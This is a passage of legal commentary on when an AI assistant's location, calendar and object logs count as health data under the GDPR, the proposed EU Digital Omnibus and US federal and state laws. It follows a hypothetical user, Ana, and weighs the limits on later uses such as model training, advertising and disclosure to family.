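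All consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that mentions health data. Turning on a phone's location setting would not be enough. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU described consent as given after the controller has presented the characteristics and purposes of the processing in an "accurate, comprehensive and easily understandable manner".

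A request to use Ana's location "to improve your experience" would not meet that standard. In a better request, the provider would explain that a location history can show visits to doctors, name the task the assistant needs it for, and let her refuse without losing unrelated features such as the key finder. Her consent would lift only the Article 9 prohibition, so the provider would still have to comply with data minimisation and purpose limitation.

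The provider cannot know in advance which users will visit a clinic. If it waits to ask for consent until the log reveals an illness, it will already have processed health data without an exception. It therefore has to ask everyone for explicit consent before logging begins, or design the log so that it does not retain medical visits.

Consent also doesn't solve the problem of other people's data. If Ana's calendar contains the entry "Dad, chemotherapy", the entry is data concerning her father's health, and she can't give explicit consent on his behalf merely because she wrote it. The household exemption covers her own use of the calendar but not the company's. No exception in Article 9(2) obviously fits an assistant that reads such an entry at her request, and the three judgments don't resolve the problem. If applied strictly, the rules could make it unlawful for the assistant to process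 ordinary family calendars.

Before a provider processes health data on a large scale, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to users and how the provider will reduce them. It must appoint a data protection officer too if such processing is one of its core activities.

### Whether the definition covers too much or too little

Nearly everybody visits a doctor, dentist or pharmacy eventually, so critics of the broad reading can argue that it turns almost every long-term location log into health data. The rule on mixed datasets strengthens their case, because Ana's visits to the clinic building could bring her entire GPS log for the year under Article 9. If providers then ask every user for explicit consent, many people will probably agree without reading the request, and the special category will no longer distinguish the data that need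 the most care.

The judgments do not treat every coordinate as health data, though. The data must allow a conclusion about the health of an identifiable person, and a location fix on the street outside a hospital supports hardly any. The mixed-data rule also applies only when the company cannot separate the data as it collects them. A phone could recognise a clinic and discard the visit before sending the log to the provider. The phone would still process the visit briefly to identify it as medical, but far less of the sensitive information would leave the phone. The criticism is more convincing about consent requests, because a provider whose filter misses some clinics still needs consent.

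Other critics object that Article 9 covers too little, because its list of special categories is closed. A location log could also show weekly visits to a debt adviser or several nights in a domestic violence shelter. Neither debt nor being a victim of violence is on the list, yet disclosing either could harm someone more than disclosing a dental appointment. In an earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove argued that easy inference makes lists of sensitive data unworkable and that the law should instead respond to harm and risk.

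Solove's proposal would focus on what a provider does with Ana's log and what could happen to her as a result. But it would require the provider to judge the danger of its own product, which it has a commercial reason to underestimate. A list at least tells the company in advance that it needs an exception. The GDPR's general rules still protect data outside the list, and European regulators treat location as data of a highly personal nature in their guidance on impact assessments. The two criticisms support different reforms, because narrowing the definition to make it more manageable would increase the amount of revealing data outside it.

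### The "directly reveal" proposal and the Digital Omnibus

In 2025, the European Commission considered narrowing the definition of data concerning health as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend several EU digital laws. A leaked draft, which noyb reproduced alongside the existing GDPR, would have limited the definition to data that "directly reveal information specifically about" someone's health status. It would also have changed Article 9(1) to cover health information only if the data directly revealed it "in relation to a specific data subject".

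The reasoning, according to a draft recital, was that the extra protection of Article 9 is proportionate only where processing could create significant risks. On this reasoning, most types of special category data pose no such risks if someone can infer the information only through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", or if the information does not concern a specific person with certainty. The GDPR's general rules in Articles 5 and 6 would be enough in those situations.

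Most of Ana's logs would have fallen outside that definition. To reveal anything about her health, her GPS fixes require an address lookup, "Dr Weiss 14:00" requires a directory, and the pill box requires a guess about its contents. A calendar entry reading "my chemotherapy" would still have counted. A note by the assistant that she had cancer probably would have too, but because the draft required certainty, the provider might have been able to argue otherwise if the note said only that either she or a relative was ill.

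The recital's claim about risk was its weakest point. In the study by Radway and colleagues, a language model made the deductions, often correctly. A company or thief with a similar model could do the same for many people at little cost, so the need for deduction might protect people less than it would if each case required an investigator with time to spare.

noyb objected that the draft would protect someone who announced that she had cancer but not someone who kept it private and whose illness a company deduced. It gave the example of a woman who lost a pregnancy that she had never disclosed online. Advertising systems had apparently inferred the pregnancy, and she continued to see advertisements for products suited to the age the child would have been. noyb also argued that the change would breach Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which uses the word "revealing".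 As a campaign group, noyb opposed much of the bill, but it was right that this part would have reversed existing case law. The draft excluded information obtained by deduction, which the Court had expressly included in *OT*.

The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal later in November 2025. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that EDPB chair Anu Talus was "quite relieved". The published proposal adds exceptions to Article 9(2), according to a comparison by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026).

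The bill must now pass both of the EU's legislative bodies. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's text keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and would permit some uses of sensitive data for biometric verification and AI training.

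The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. A draft report from its civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR (Tar, 2026, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Members have also tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the bill, according to noyb's *Ranking*, and some would narrow the scope of privacy protection. The "directly reveal" wording, or something like it, could therefore return during the negotiations.

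In October, Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate a final text with the Council. That date now looks uncertain. In December 2026, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the European People's Party, its largest group. Until a new law takes effect, regulators and national courts must keep applying the current definition as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

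## When a log counts as health data in US law

How US law treats Ana's logs depends first on who holds them and then on where she lives, because the country has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. HIPAA protects health information within the medical system, another federal rule requires some health apps to report breaches, and state laws cover some of the rest.

### One GPS log, three possible holders

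HIPAA applies to health care providers only if they send health information electronically for certain transactions, such as insurance claims. The current wording is in *§ 160.102 Applicability* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

If a hospital offers a patient an AI assistant that keeps a GPS log, HIPAA generally protects the log, and the hospital must follow HIPAA's rules on using and disclosing it, including the minimum necessary standard. *Use of Online Tracking Technologies by HIPAA Covered Entities and Business Associates*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, includes geolocation among the details that generally become protected health information when a hospital's app collects them. A federal court in Texas struck down part of this guidance in June 2024, but that part concerned visits to public web pages that need no login.

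The log has the same protection if the hospital hires a software company to run the assistant. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) describes a developer that a provider pays to counsel patients remotely and monitor their food and exercise. The developer is a business associate, HIPAA's term for a firm that handles identifiable health information for an organisation the law covers, so HIPAA binds it too.

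If Ana instead downloads an assistant from a consumer company, HIPAA does not apply to that company's log. In HHS's scenarios, this is true even if a doctor recommended the app, the patient copied her medical records into it, or it exchanges records with the doctor's system at her request. The developer is still working for the patient, not the doctor. HHS also describes a developer that supplies one version of an app to a health plan and sells another directly to the public. HIPAA covers only the health plan's version, provided that the developer keeps the two sets of data separate.

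As a result, HIPAA could protect Ana's trip to the supermarket in a hospital's log but not her oncology visits in a consumer company's log. One defence is that patients have to confide in a hospital to get treatment, whereas nobody has to use an assistant. But people can only weigh that choice if they know the protection is missing. *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, says most people may wrongly assume that the law protects health information on their phones as it does their medical records.

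### Is a general assistant a "vendor of personal health records"?

Some companies outside HIPAA must follow the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first issued in 2009. The rule requires "vendors of personal health records" to tell users and the FTC about a breach, and to tell the media too if the breach affects at least 500 residents of a state. A breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure, such as passing health details to an advertiser without permission. The rule does not cover information encrypted to a standard that HHS specifies.

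The FTC's amended *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which took effect that July, does not limit what data a company may collect or how long it may keep that data. The agency only recommends retention limits, in the explanation published with the rule.

Under the amended rule, a personal health record is an electronic record of someone's identifiable health information. The record must be technically able to draw information from multiple sources, and it must be managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for that person. A health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse must also have created or received the health information.

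Ana's assistant easily meets the condition about sources. The FTC gives the example of a diet app that takes weight from the user and appointments from the phone's calendar. The calendar counts as a second source even though its entries aren't health information. Ana's record also exists mainly for her benefit. Her clinic visits could supply the health information, since the FTC includes what a company infers about health from data such as location and purchases.

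It is harder to say whether a health care provider created or received that information. Ana's GPS fixes go to a software company, not to Dr Weiss. But the FTC's definition of a provider includes any company whose online service offers "mechanisms to track" such things as diseases, medications, symptoms, sleep and diet, or offers "other health-related services or tools". If the assistant is such a service, its maker is a provider under this rule.

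The FTC limits this broad definition by requiring that the product relate "more than tangentially" to health. It gives the example of a general retailer whose app shows customers their past purchases. The app alone doesn't make the retailer a vendor of personal health records, even though a listed purchase such as a pregnancy test may reveal something about a customer's health. An assistant that finds keys and plans journeys is in a similar position, even if some of those journeys are to a clinic.

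That would probably change if the company promoted the assistant for tracking medicines. Finding a lost pill box is much like finding keys, but checking the box for missed doses is tracking medication. It is unclear how the rule applies to the many assistants that fall between these examples, because they answer medical questions when asked but their makers sell them for general use.

### The dispute over the rule and the 2026 rescission

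Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the 2024 amendments. Holyoak (2024), joined by Andrew Ferguson, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the amendments went beyond the powers Congress had granted. The underlying statute lists hospitals, physicians and similar professionals before it refers to "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies". In her view, that phrase covers only people and organisations similar to those listed.

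Holyoak also called the FTC's reasoning circular, because an app developer becomes a provider by offering the app, and the app's data then qualify because this "provider" received them. The "more than tangentially" limit appears only in the FTC's explanation, not in the rule. Holyoak asked whether a petrol station with a loyalty app would cross that limit by starting to sell pregnancy tests. The FTC replied that its definitions closely follow the statute, which Congress passed to cover companies that HIPAA does not.

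This disagreement matters a great deal for inferred information. Holyoak accepted that the original rule covered GoodRx, a prescription discount service, because it received information from pharmacies and other sources in the health system. By the same reasoning, the rule could cover an assistant that imported Ana's records from both her clinic and her pharmacy, but it would not cover one that only inferred from her GPS log that she might have cancer.

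On 9 September 2026, the FTC withdrew its 2021 policy statement, *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices*. In that statement, the FTC had declared that developers of health apps were providers under the original rule. It included the example of an app that combined the user's blood sugar readings with dates from the phone's calendar.

Health apps' duty to notify customers after a breach did not end when the FTC rescinded its policy statement, though the headline of Johnson (2026), *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, could suggest otherwise. In its *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC says that the 2024 rulemaking had superseded the statement, and it leaves the amended rule in force. The FTC withdrew its reading of the old rule and its promise to enforce the rule on that basis. The 2024 explanation, which has its own calendar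 example, still stands.

But enforcement may become less predictable. Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and Johnson reports that all its current commissioners are Republican appointees. A company could also challenge the 2024 definitions in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

### Washington's definition, clause by clause

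Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects more of Ana's logs than either federal regime. It took effect in March 2024 for most businesses and in June 2024 for small ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *State General Privacy Law Tracker*. It applies to companies that do business in Washington or target its consumers, if they determine "the purpose and means" of handling the data. The GDPR uses a similar test to define a controller.

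The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines consumer health data as personal information that is linked or reasonably linkable to a consumer and "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". A consumer is a person acting in a personal or household capacity who is a Washington resident or whose health data a company collects there. Consumer health data excludes de-identified data and certain publicly available information.

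The definition lists thirteen examples of health status. Some are plainly medical, such as diagnoses, treatment and the use of prescribed medication. Another covers data that identify "a consumer seeking health care services". The entry "Dr Weiss 14:00" probably fits, even if nobody looks up the doctor's specialty, because the name and time suggest a medical appointment.

The example most relevant to a GPS log covers precise location data that "could reasonably indicate" a consumer's attempt to get health services or supplies. Location is precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, about 530 metres. The radius refers to the accuracy of the data, not Ana's distance from a clinic. In a city centre, a fix accurate to 500 metres would count as precise, but there might be so many offices within that radius that the fix indicated nothing about health.

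Ana's GPS fixes in the clinic building should pass both parts. As in EU law, it doesn't matter whether she went to the dentist or the oncologist. A single visit could be enough, even an unsuccessful one, because the Act refers to an "attempt". If she was only driving her father, the fixes could still reasonably indicate that she was seeking care herself. A receptionist's daily commute to the same building would be different, both because it suggests a job and because the Act excludes people acting in an employment context.

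Google's coarsened locations would probably not count as precise, because a circle of 3 square kilometres has a radius of nearly 980 metres, well above Washington's limit. But the Act defines "collect" to include accessing and otherwise processing data, so a company that coarsens a precise location on its own servers has already collected the precise location.

**Derived information.** The last example covers information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning, if the company processes it to associate a consumer with any of the other health data on the list. This clause would cover Target's prediction that a customer was pregnant, but not a list of the same customer's purchases if Target had never used it to make a prediction.

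Whether this clause applies therefore depends partly on what the company does, while the location clause depends on what the data could indicate. Ana's months of ordinary GPS fixes do not become consumer health data just because someone could run a depression detector on them. If her provider runs one and adds "possible depression" to her account, the clause covers that label. It is less clear whether it also covers the fixes used as input. The provider processed them to associate Ana with a condition, but they are raw measurements, not information derived from other data.

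The Act sets no minimum accuracy for an inference. A company could argue that a label that is usually wrong does not "identify" anyone's health status, as the opening words require. That argument would be harder to make if the company had stored the label under Ana's name. The Act also regulates making the label, because "collect" includes "infer" and "derive". The company would need her consent unless the inference was necessary for a service she had requested.

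| Ana's data | Relevant part of the definition | Is it consumer health data in Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| GPS fixes at the clinic building | Precise location indicating an attempt to get care | Yes |
| Her other GPS fixes | Derived information | Generally not, unless the provider uses them to infer a condition or they show another health-related visit |
| Wi-Fi scans | Precise location, or data identifying someone seeking care | Probably for "Oncology Guest", or once the provider works out that she was at the clinic |
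| "Dr Weiss 14:00" | Data identifying someone seeking care | Probably |
| Pill box openings | Medication or treatment | Probably if the assistant tracks doses, otherwise uncertain |
| "Possible depression" | Derived information | Yes |

The definition of consumer health data has no equivalent of the EU rule on mixed datasets. The 3,120 location fixes from Ana's clinic visits would be consumer health data, but they would not automatically make the other 522,480 fixes from the same year consumer health data too. A company that could separate the two groups would have less data to treat as health data.

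Washington's list of consumer health data also includes biometric data, such as images of a face from which software can extract an identifying template. Ana's key-finding camera could therefore produce consumer health data whenever someone walks past it, even if the object log records nothing medical. The image would count only if it is linked or linkable to that person and the resulting data identifies them.

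The Act also restricts geofences, which it defines as virtual boundaries within 2,000 feet of a place. The Washington State Legislature says it intended to outlaw their use around facilities that provide health care services. An AI assistant provider that wants to detect clinic visits and delete them from its logs should check whether its filter creates such a boundary.

### Nevada and Connecticut

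Nevada's health data law, which also took effect in March 2024, has many of the same categories as Washington's but covers only information that a company uses to identify a consumer's health status. Its location category also depends on how the company uses the data. Connecticut took a similar approach in 2023, when it amended its general privacy law to cover personal data that a company uses to identify someone's health condition or diagnosis.

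If Ana moved to Nevada, an assistant that used her GPS log only to plan journeys would probably hold no consumer health data in that log. The log would start to contain such data if the assistant used her clinic visits to conclude that she was a cancer patient and might want advice about nausea. Companies may find this test easier to apply because they know how they use their data. But someone who stole the log could identify the clinic even if the company had never tried to.

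### Laws that protect precise location whatever it reveals

Other state laws avoid these questions by treating all precise location as sensitive data. California's consumer privacy law applies to data that place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, about 560 metres, and lets consumers limit some uses of them. Virginia, Connecticut and several other states use 1,750 feet and generally require consent before a company processes such data.

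Some states also ban the sale of certain personal data. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, prohibits selling sensitive data, including precise location. Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026. Both bans apply even if the user consents to the sale.

These laws would cover all 525,600 of Ana's yearly GPS fixes, if they are accurate enough. Nobody would have to decide whether she saw the dentist or the oncologist, or whether she or her father was the patient. The laws would also protect records of visits to a debt adviser or a domestic violence shelter, which health data laws may miss.

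The rules on location do not cover the words in her calendar or the openings of her pill box, although other provisions may. They can also miss coarse locations that reveal more when combined with other entries. Twenty-six entries placing Ana somewhere in a large district would reveal little about her health, but the same entries beside "Dr Weiss 14:00" could suggest regular treatment. A ban on sales does not by itself stop the assistant's own company from using the log for advertising.

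### Bills in Congress

Two pending federal bills could change how the law treats companies outside HIPAA. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the broader one, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in November 2025. Its original text would require HHS to consult the FTC and write privacy, security and breach rules for these companies. It would cover identifiable information relating to a person's health or care, even if no health care provider had created or received it. This would avoid the circular reasoning Holyoak criticised, because an app company would not have to count as a provider for the law to protect its data.

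The original definition did not mention location. The Senate health committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the amended version adds precise geolocation that could reasonably indicate an attempt to obtain a health care service or supply. The wording is nearly the same as Washington's, so it should cover Ana's clinic visits. The amended bill would also limit collection, processing and retention to what is reasonably necessary, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud and completing a transaction the user requested.

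The committee sent the amended bill to the full Senate on 4 August (U.S. Senate, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026). The last action listed in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that day. The bill still needs to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

Even then, Ana would not gain protection immediately. In the Petrie-Flom Center article, the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu writes that HHS and the FTC would have 18 months to write the detailed rules. Liu expects the agencies to write narrow rules for fear of lawsuits. In June 2025, a judge in Texas struck down an HHS rule that had given extra protection to reproductive health information in medical records. If Liu is right, the explicit mention of location matters, because agencies could defend a rule on clinic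 visits more easily than one on signs of depression in months of movement data.

Individuals could not sue under the bill, but stronger state laws would remain in force, so Ana could keep her protection under Washington's Act. The Senate HELP Committee's summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, adds that HHS would have to issue guidance on applying the minimum necessary standard to health data used for AI.

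The second bill, from June 2026, concerns the sale of health and location data that people give to AI systems. Its subject is closer to Ana's assistant, but how much of her data it would cover depends on whether "give" includes data that a phone records automatically. Ana typed "Dr Weiss 14:00" herself, but her phone recorded the 3,120 location fixes at the clinic without any further action from her.

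## Purpose limitation for a general-purpose assistant

A provider that may lawfully collect Ana's logs still can't use them for any purpose it likes. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires the provider to have "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" when it collects data, and to use the data later only in ways compatible with those purposes.

Nobody can judge whether advertising is compatible with the original purpose without knowing that purpose. If the provider had written only "to help you", almost any later use would fit.

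### Whether "everyday assistance" is specific enough

In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party said a purpose must be detailed enough to show which processing it includes and which it doesn't. It said phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" would usually fail this test without more detail. "Everyday assistance" has the same problem. It could cover a reminder to leave for the clinic, but also a suggestion that Ana see a therapist or an offer of travel insurance.

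The opinion does, however, allow one overall purpose to cover several closely related operations, so reading the calendar, estimating the journey and sounding an alert could all come under "reminding you when to leave".

Deciding where one purpose ends and another begins is harder. A practical test is whether Ana could sensibly want one function and refuse the other. She could want help finding her keys without wanting departure reminders, and the two functions need different data, so they are separate purposes. Finding the pill box and checking it for missed doses use the same object log, but she might well accept the first and refuse the second, so they should be separate purposes too.

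In its guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB divides an assistant's work in a similar way, into four common purposes: carrying out requests, improving the assistant by training its models, recognising users by their voices, and profiling them for personalised content or advertising. Each request narrows the first purpose, though "carrying out requests" sounds as broad as "everyday assistance". In one of the guidelines' examples, a passenger asks a car's assistant for the way to the nearest petrol station, and the assistant needs the car's position to answer.

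Ana's phone, however, records her location all day, before she has asked anything. The EDPB recommends deleting personal data once the assistant has answered a query, unless the provider has a valid legal basis for keeping them for a specific purpose. A provider therefore can't justify keeping last month's GPS data by pointing to a question Ana might ask one day. To keep them, it would have to offer a defined function, such as showing her where she has been, and she would have to choose it.

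### Carrying out a request and everything else

The most useful distinction in the guidelines is between what an assistant needs to carry out a request and everything else, and it matters under two laws in turn.

The ePrivacy Directive applies when the provider reads data from Ana's phone. Its exception for requested services covers what the assistant needs to carry out her requests. According to the EDPB, the provider needs consent to read the data for any other purpose, such as building a profile of her.

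The GDPR requires a legal basis for what the provider does next with the data. The provider's contract with Ana usually can't be the basis for improving the service, because people sign up for an assistant that already works. In the guidelines' example, a user has to repeat a command three times, and the company passes the recordings to human reviewers and adds the corrected transcripts to its training data. This may help the next user, but the company didn't need to do it to perform the contract.

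Whether personalisation is part of the service depends on what the service is, how the company promotes it, what an average user expects and whether the assistant could work without personalisation. Learning that Ana walks slowly and should leave five minutes earlier is arguably part of a departure reminder. In the EDPB's view, users never explicitly request profiling for advertisements, so the company must always ask for consent to it. The company should also offer a separate opt-in for each purpose, which rules out a single "Allow" button for reminders, model training and advertising.

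The rule on reading data from a device may also limit how a company reuses that data. In its 2021 guidelines on connected cars, the EDPB said that a company can't justify reuse by arguing that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It needs new consent, or a law that permits the new use. Otherwise, a company could read Ana's location without consent to send a reminder, and then reuse it for something that would have required consent from the start.

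On this view, the provider couldn't use the compatibility test for Ana's GPS and Wi-Fi logs. The test could still apply to data from elsewhere, such as an online calendar that she linked to the assistant. But the EDPB's guidelines don't bind courts, and the GDPR's compatibility rule has no explicit exclusion for data read from a device. A provider could therefore still argue that a new use is compatible.

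### Five later uses of Ana's logs

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a later use is compatible:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are special category data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that someone holding a key can reverse

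The Article gives the factors no weights, and companies may consider others. The Court of Justice interpreted the listed factors in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), a case about a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer records into a test database. The Court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the later one, so that the later use doesn't depart from customers' legitimate expectations.

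Suppose Ana's provider collected her logs to remind her when to leave and to help her find objects. The nature of the data counts against every new use in the table, because the logs can reveal treatment for cancer.

| Later use | Link to the original purposes | Would Ana expect it? | Possible consequences | Helpful safeguards | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general AI model | Weak | Probably not | The model might reproduce her data | Artificial or pseudonymised logs | Probably not |
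| Advertising | None | No | Advertisements could expose her illness | Few | No |
| Unrequested wellness alert | Weak | No | False alarm and a new record about her health | Analysis on the phone, with nothing stored | Probably not |
| Disclosure to a family carer | Depends on why she uses the assistant | Only if she arranged it | Timely help, or loss of privacy within the family | Her approval of each message | Usually not |
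| Medical research | None | Perhaps not | Someone could identify her | Pseudonymisation and restricted access | Yes, with the required safeguards |

**Model training.** Some technical work on the logs is easier to defend than the table suggests. In *Digi*, the Court linked fixing errors in a customer database to providing the service, because the errors could harm the service. By the same reasoning, Ana's provider could examine her log to find out why a reminder came late. But training a general model that will also write other people's emails has little connection to getting her to an appointment.

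Training is also hard to undo. Under the EDPB guidelines, a company must stop using a person's data for further training if that person withdraws consent, but it need not delete a model it has already trained. The EDPB also warns that attackers have recovered personal information from trained models. Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, count the high cost of removing personal data from a trained model among the main practical obstacles to applying purpose limitation.

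**Advertising.** Ana shared her location to arrive on time. If the provider used it to select advertisements for wigs or nausea remedies, anyone who saw her screen might guess that she had cancer. Encrypting the log would protect it from thieves but wouldn't change what the advertisements reveal.

Suppose the assistant detects that Ana has stayed at home more in March and, without being asked, tells her she might be depressed. The EDPB gives assessing someone's health as an example of a purpose far beyond what users of a voice assistant reasonably expect, though the provider has a reasonable defence in that it means to help and nobody else sees the message.

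Such alerts would also usually be wrong, because GPS data are a weak guide to depression, and the provider would create a false record about the mental health of nearly everyone it alerted. There would be no compatibility problem if Ana had turned the feature on herself after a clear explanation, because detecting signs of depression would then be one of the original purposes.

**Disclosure to a family carer.** If Ana asks the assistant to text her sister after every clinic visit, sending the text carries out her request. If the provider decides on its own to alert the sister when Ana's pill box stays shut, it may disclose an illness that Ana has kept from her family. Such an alert would be closer to the purpose of an assistant sold to help relatives look after someone, provided that Ana understood the arrangement when she began using it.

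The sister might also ask the assistant where Ana was on Tuesday. The EDPB warns that, without access controls, anyone who can speak to a voice assistant could obtain another user's messages or calendar entries. A request can justify using Ana's log only if the person making it is entitled to the information.

**Medical research.** Research has an advantage over the other four uses because, under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89(1). These include data minimisation, and pseudonymisation where the study can still achieve its aims. A hospital could therefore study how patients travel to chemotherapy even if Ana never expected her logs to be used this way. But pseudonymisation would be a weak protection, because GPS logs that place someone at the same address every night show where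 that person lives.

A company might also describe its own product development as research. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would state that research is compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) factors. A recital in the Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), described research as taking place in "academic, industry and other settings". Excluding companies would be hard to justify because commercial research can be valuable, but a broader definition could allow more model training to qualify for the research exception.

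### Why a compatible use can still breach Article 9

According to recital 50 of the GDPR, a provider whose new use of data is compatible with the original purpose needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed it to collect the data. But Article 9 separately prohibits processing health data, and it has no general exception for compatible uses.

Suppose Ana explicitly consented to the use of her health data for departure reminders. Article 9(2)(a) lifts the prohibition only for the "specified purposes" to which she agreed. If the provider later trained a model on her clinic visits, her consent wouldn't cover the training, even if a court found it compatible with reminders. The provider would have to ask her again or find another exception.

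The same is true of research. Article 5(1)(b) presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose, but Article 9(2)(j) allows research on health data only under EU or national law that includes suitable protections. Without such a law, researchers would normally need explicit consent.

In an emergency, Article 9(2)(c) permits processing to protect someone's vital interests if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An assistant could use this exception to send an unconscious user's location to an ambulance, but not to send weekly reports about a competent adult to their sister.

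### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that has been in force since March 2025. From March 2029, it will require organisations that hold certain kinds of health data to make them available for research and some other public purposes to applicants with a permit from a public body. People can opt out, and permit holders may not use the data for advertising.

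The kinds of data include data from "wellness applications" and information about behaviour that affects health. These seem broad enough to include Ana's logs, but the duty applies only to particular holders, including health care organisations, companies that develop products for the health or care sectors, and makers of wellness applications. A wellness application is one that its manufacturer intends people to use for processing health data, specifically to provide information about their health or to deliver care outside the health care system.

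A general assistant sold for planning journeys and finding keys should therefore fall outside the regulation, even if its logs reveal cancer treatment. If the company promotes a medicine-tracking feature for health, the regulation could cover at least the data from that feature. A hospital that ran the assistant for its patients would already have a duty to share certain health data.

### Washington and California

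Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, a company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary for a product or service the person has requested. Because the Act defines "collect" to include processing, this rule also restricts later uses of data the company already holds, and the Act has no compatibility test for those uses.

Ana's provider could use data about her clinic visits for departure reminders without her consent if the reminders required that data. Using it for model training, advertising or an unrequested wellness alert would require her consent for that specific purpose. Sharing it with her sister would require separate consent unless Ana had requested a service that needed the data to be shared. To sell it, the provider would need a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. The Act exempts some regulated medical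 research.

The exception for requested services applies only if the person whose health data the company collects is the one who requested the service. If Ana writes "Dad, chemotherapy" in an ordinary family calendar, her father hasn't requested the service, so the provider can't rely on Ana's wish for a reminder. Read literally, the Act requires the father's consent. The GDPR creates much the same problem.

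California's consumer privacy law has a more flexible test and covers all personal information. The test, set out in its regulations, is whether a company's purpose matches what the people concerned would reasonably expect. The factors include their relationship with the company, the type and source of the information, and how clearly the company explained its plans. In one example from the regulations, people wouldn't expect a flashlight app to collect their location to provide a light.

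A company may also use information for another purpose it has disclosed, if that purpose is compatible with the context of collection. In two examples from the regulations that are relevant to model training, fixing errors in a service someone requested is strongly linked to what that person expected, while using information collected for cloud storage to develop an unrelated facial recognition service is only weakly linked. Under this test, Ana's provider could probably use her information to fix late reminders, but it would struggle to justify using it to train an unrelated product without her consent.

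California's approach is better suited to uses that a legislature didn't foresee, while Washington's gives Ana a clearer answer. California's test depends on what people expect, so it protects them less if their expectations fall. If every assistant company trains on its customers' calendars and says so prominently, people will come to expect it, and a company could cite that expectation in its defence. Washington's rule would still require consent or necessity, however common the practice became.

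### AI training in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would give companies an easier legal basis for some model training. Under its proposed Article 88c, companies could rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data when developing or operating AI. This legal basis, set out in Article 6 of the GDPR, doesn't require consent, but a company must weigh its interests against those of the people affected. The proposal would require extra safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

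The Council changed course during its negotiations. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected the new article. According to Tar and Newman (2026), a draft dated 21 May again suggested that AI development could rely on legitimate interests. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that the Council's presidency had produced five compromise texts by late June.

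The position the Council agreed in October includes the permission as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the company must still balance the competing interests. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to AI processing on any legal basis. But this right is weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's proposal, because Article 21 generally lets a company refuse an objection by showing compelling grounds. Companies could train AI on personal data even without pseudonymising the data, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

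Health data would be subject to a narrower exception. Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen describes it, training data may contain health data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect health data deliberately. A company that finds any must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must prevent the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties.

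*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that Article 88bis would make nearly any use of personal data lawful as long as it involved AI. That goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, which keeps a balancing requirement that a company could fail. But noyb has a good point that the safeguards add little, because the right to object and the general duty to take protective measures already apply under the GDPR. Much would depend on how strictly regulators examined each company's balancing exercise.

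The change would help Ana's provider less than the dispute suggests. Article 88bis supplies a legal basis, but that doesn't by itself make training compatible with the purpose for which the provider collected her logs. The exception for health data also fits poorly, because a company that trains on thousands of people's calendars knows it will find medical appointments. It would have difficulty calling them incidental unless it had first tried to filter them out.

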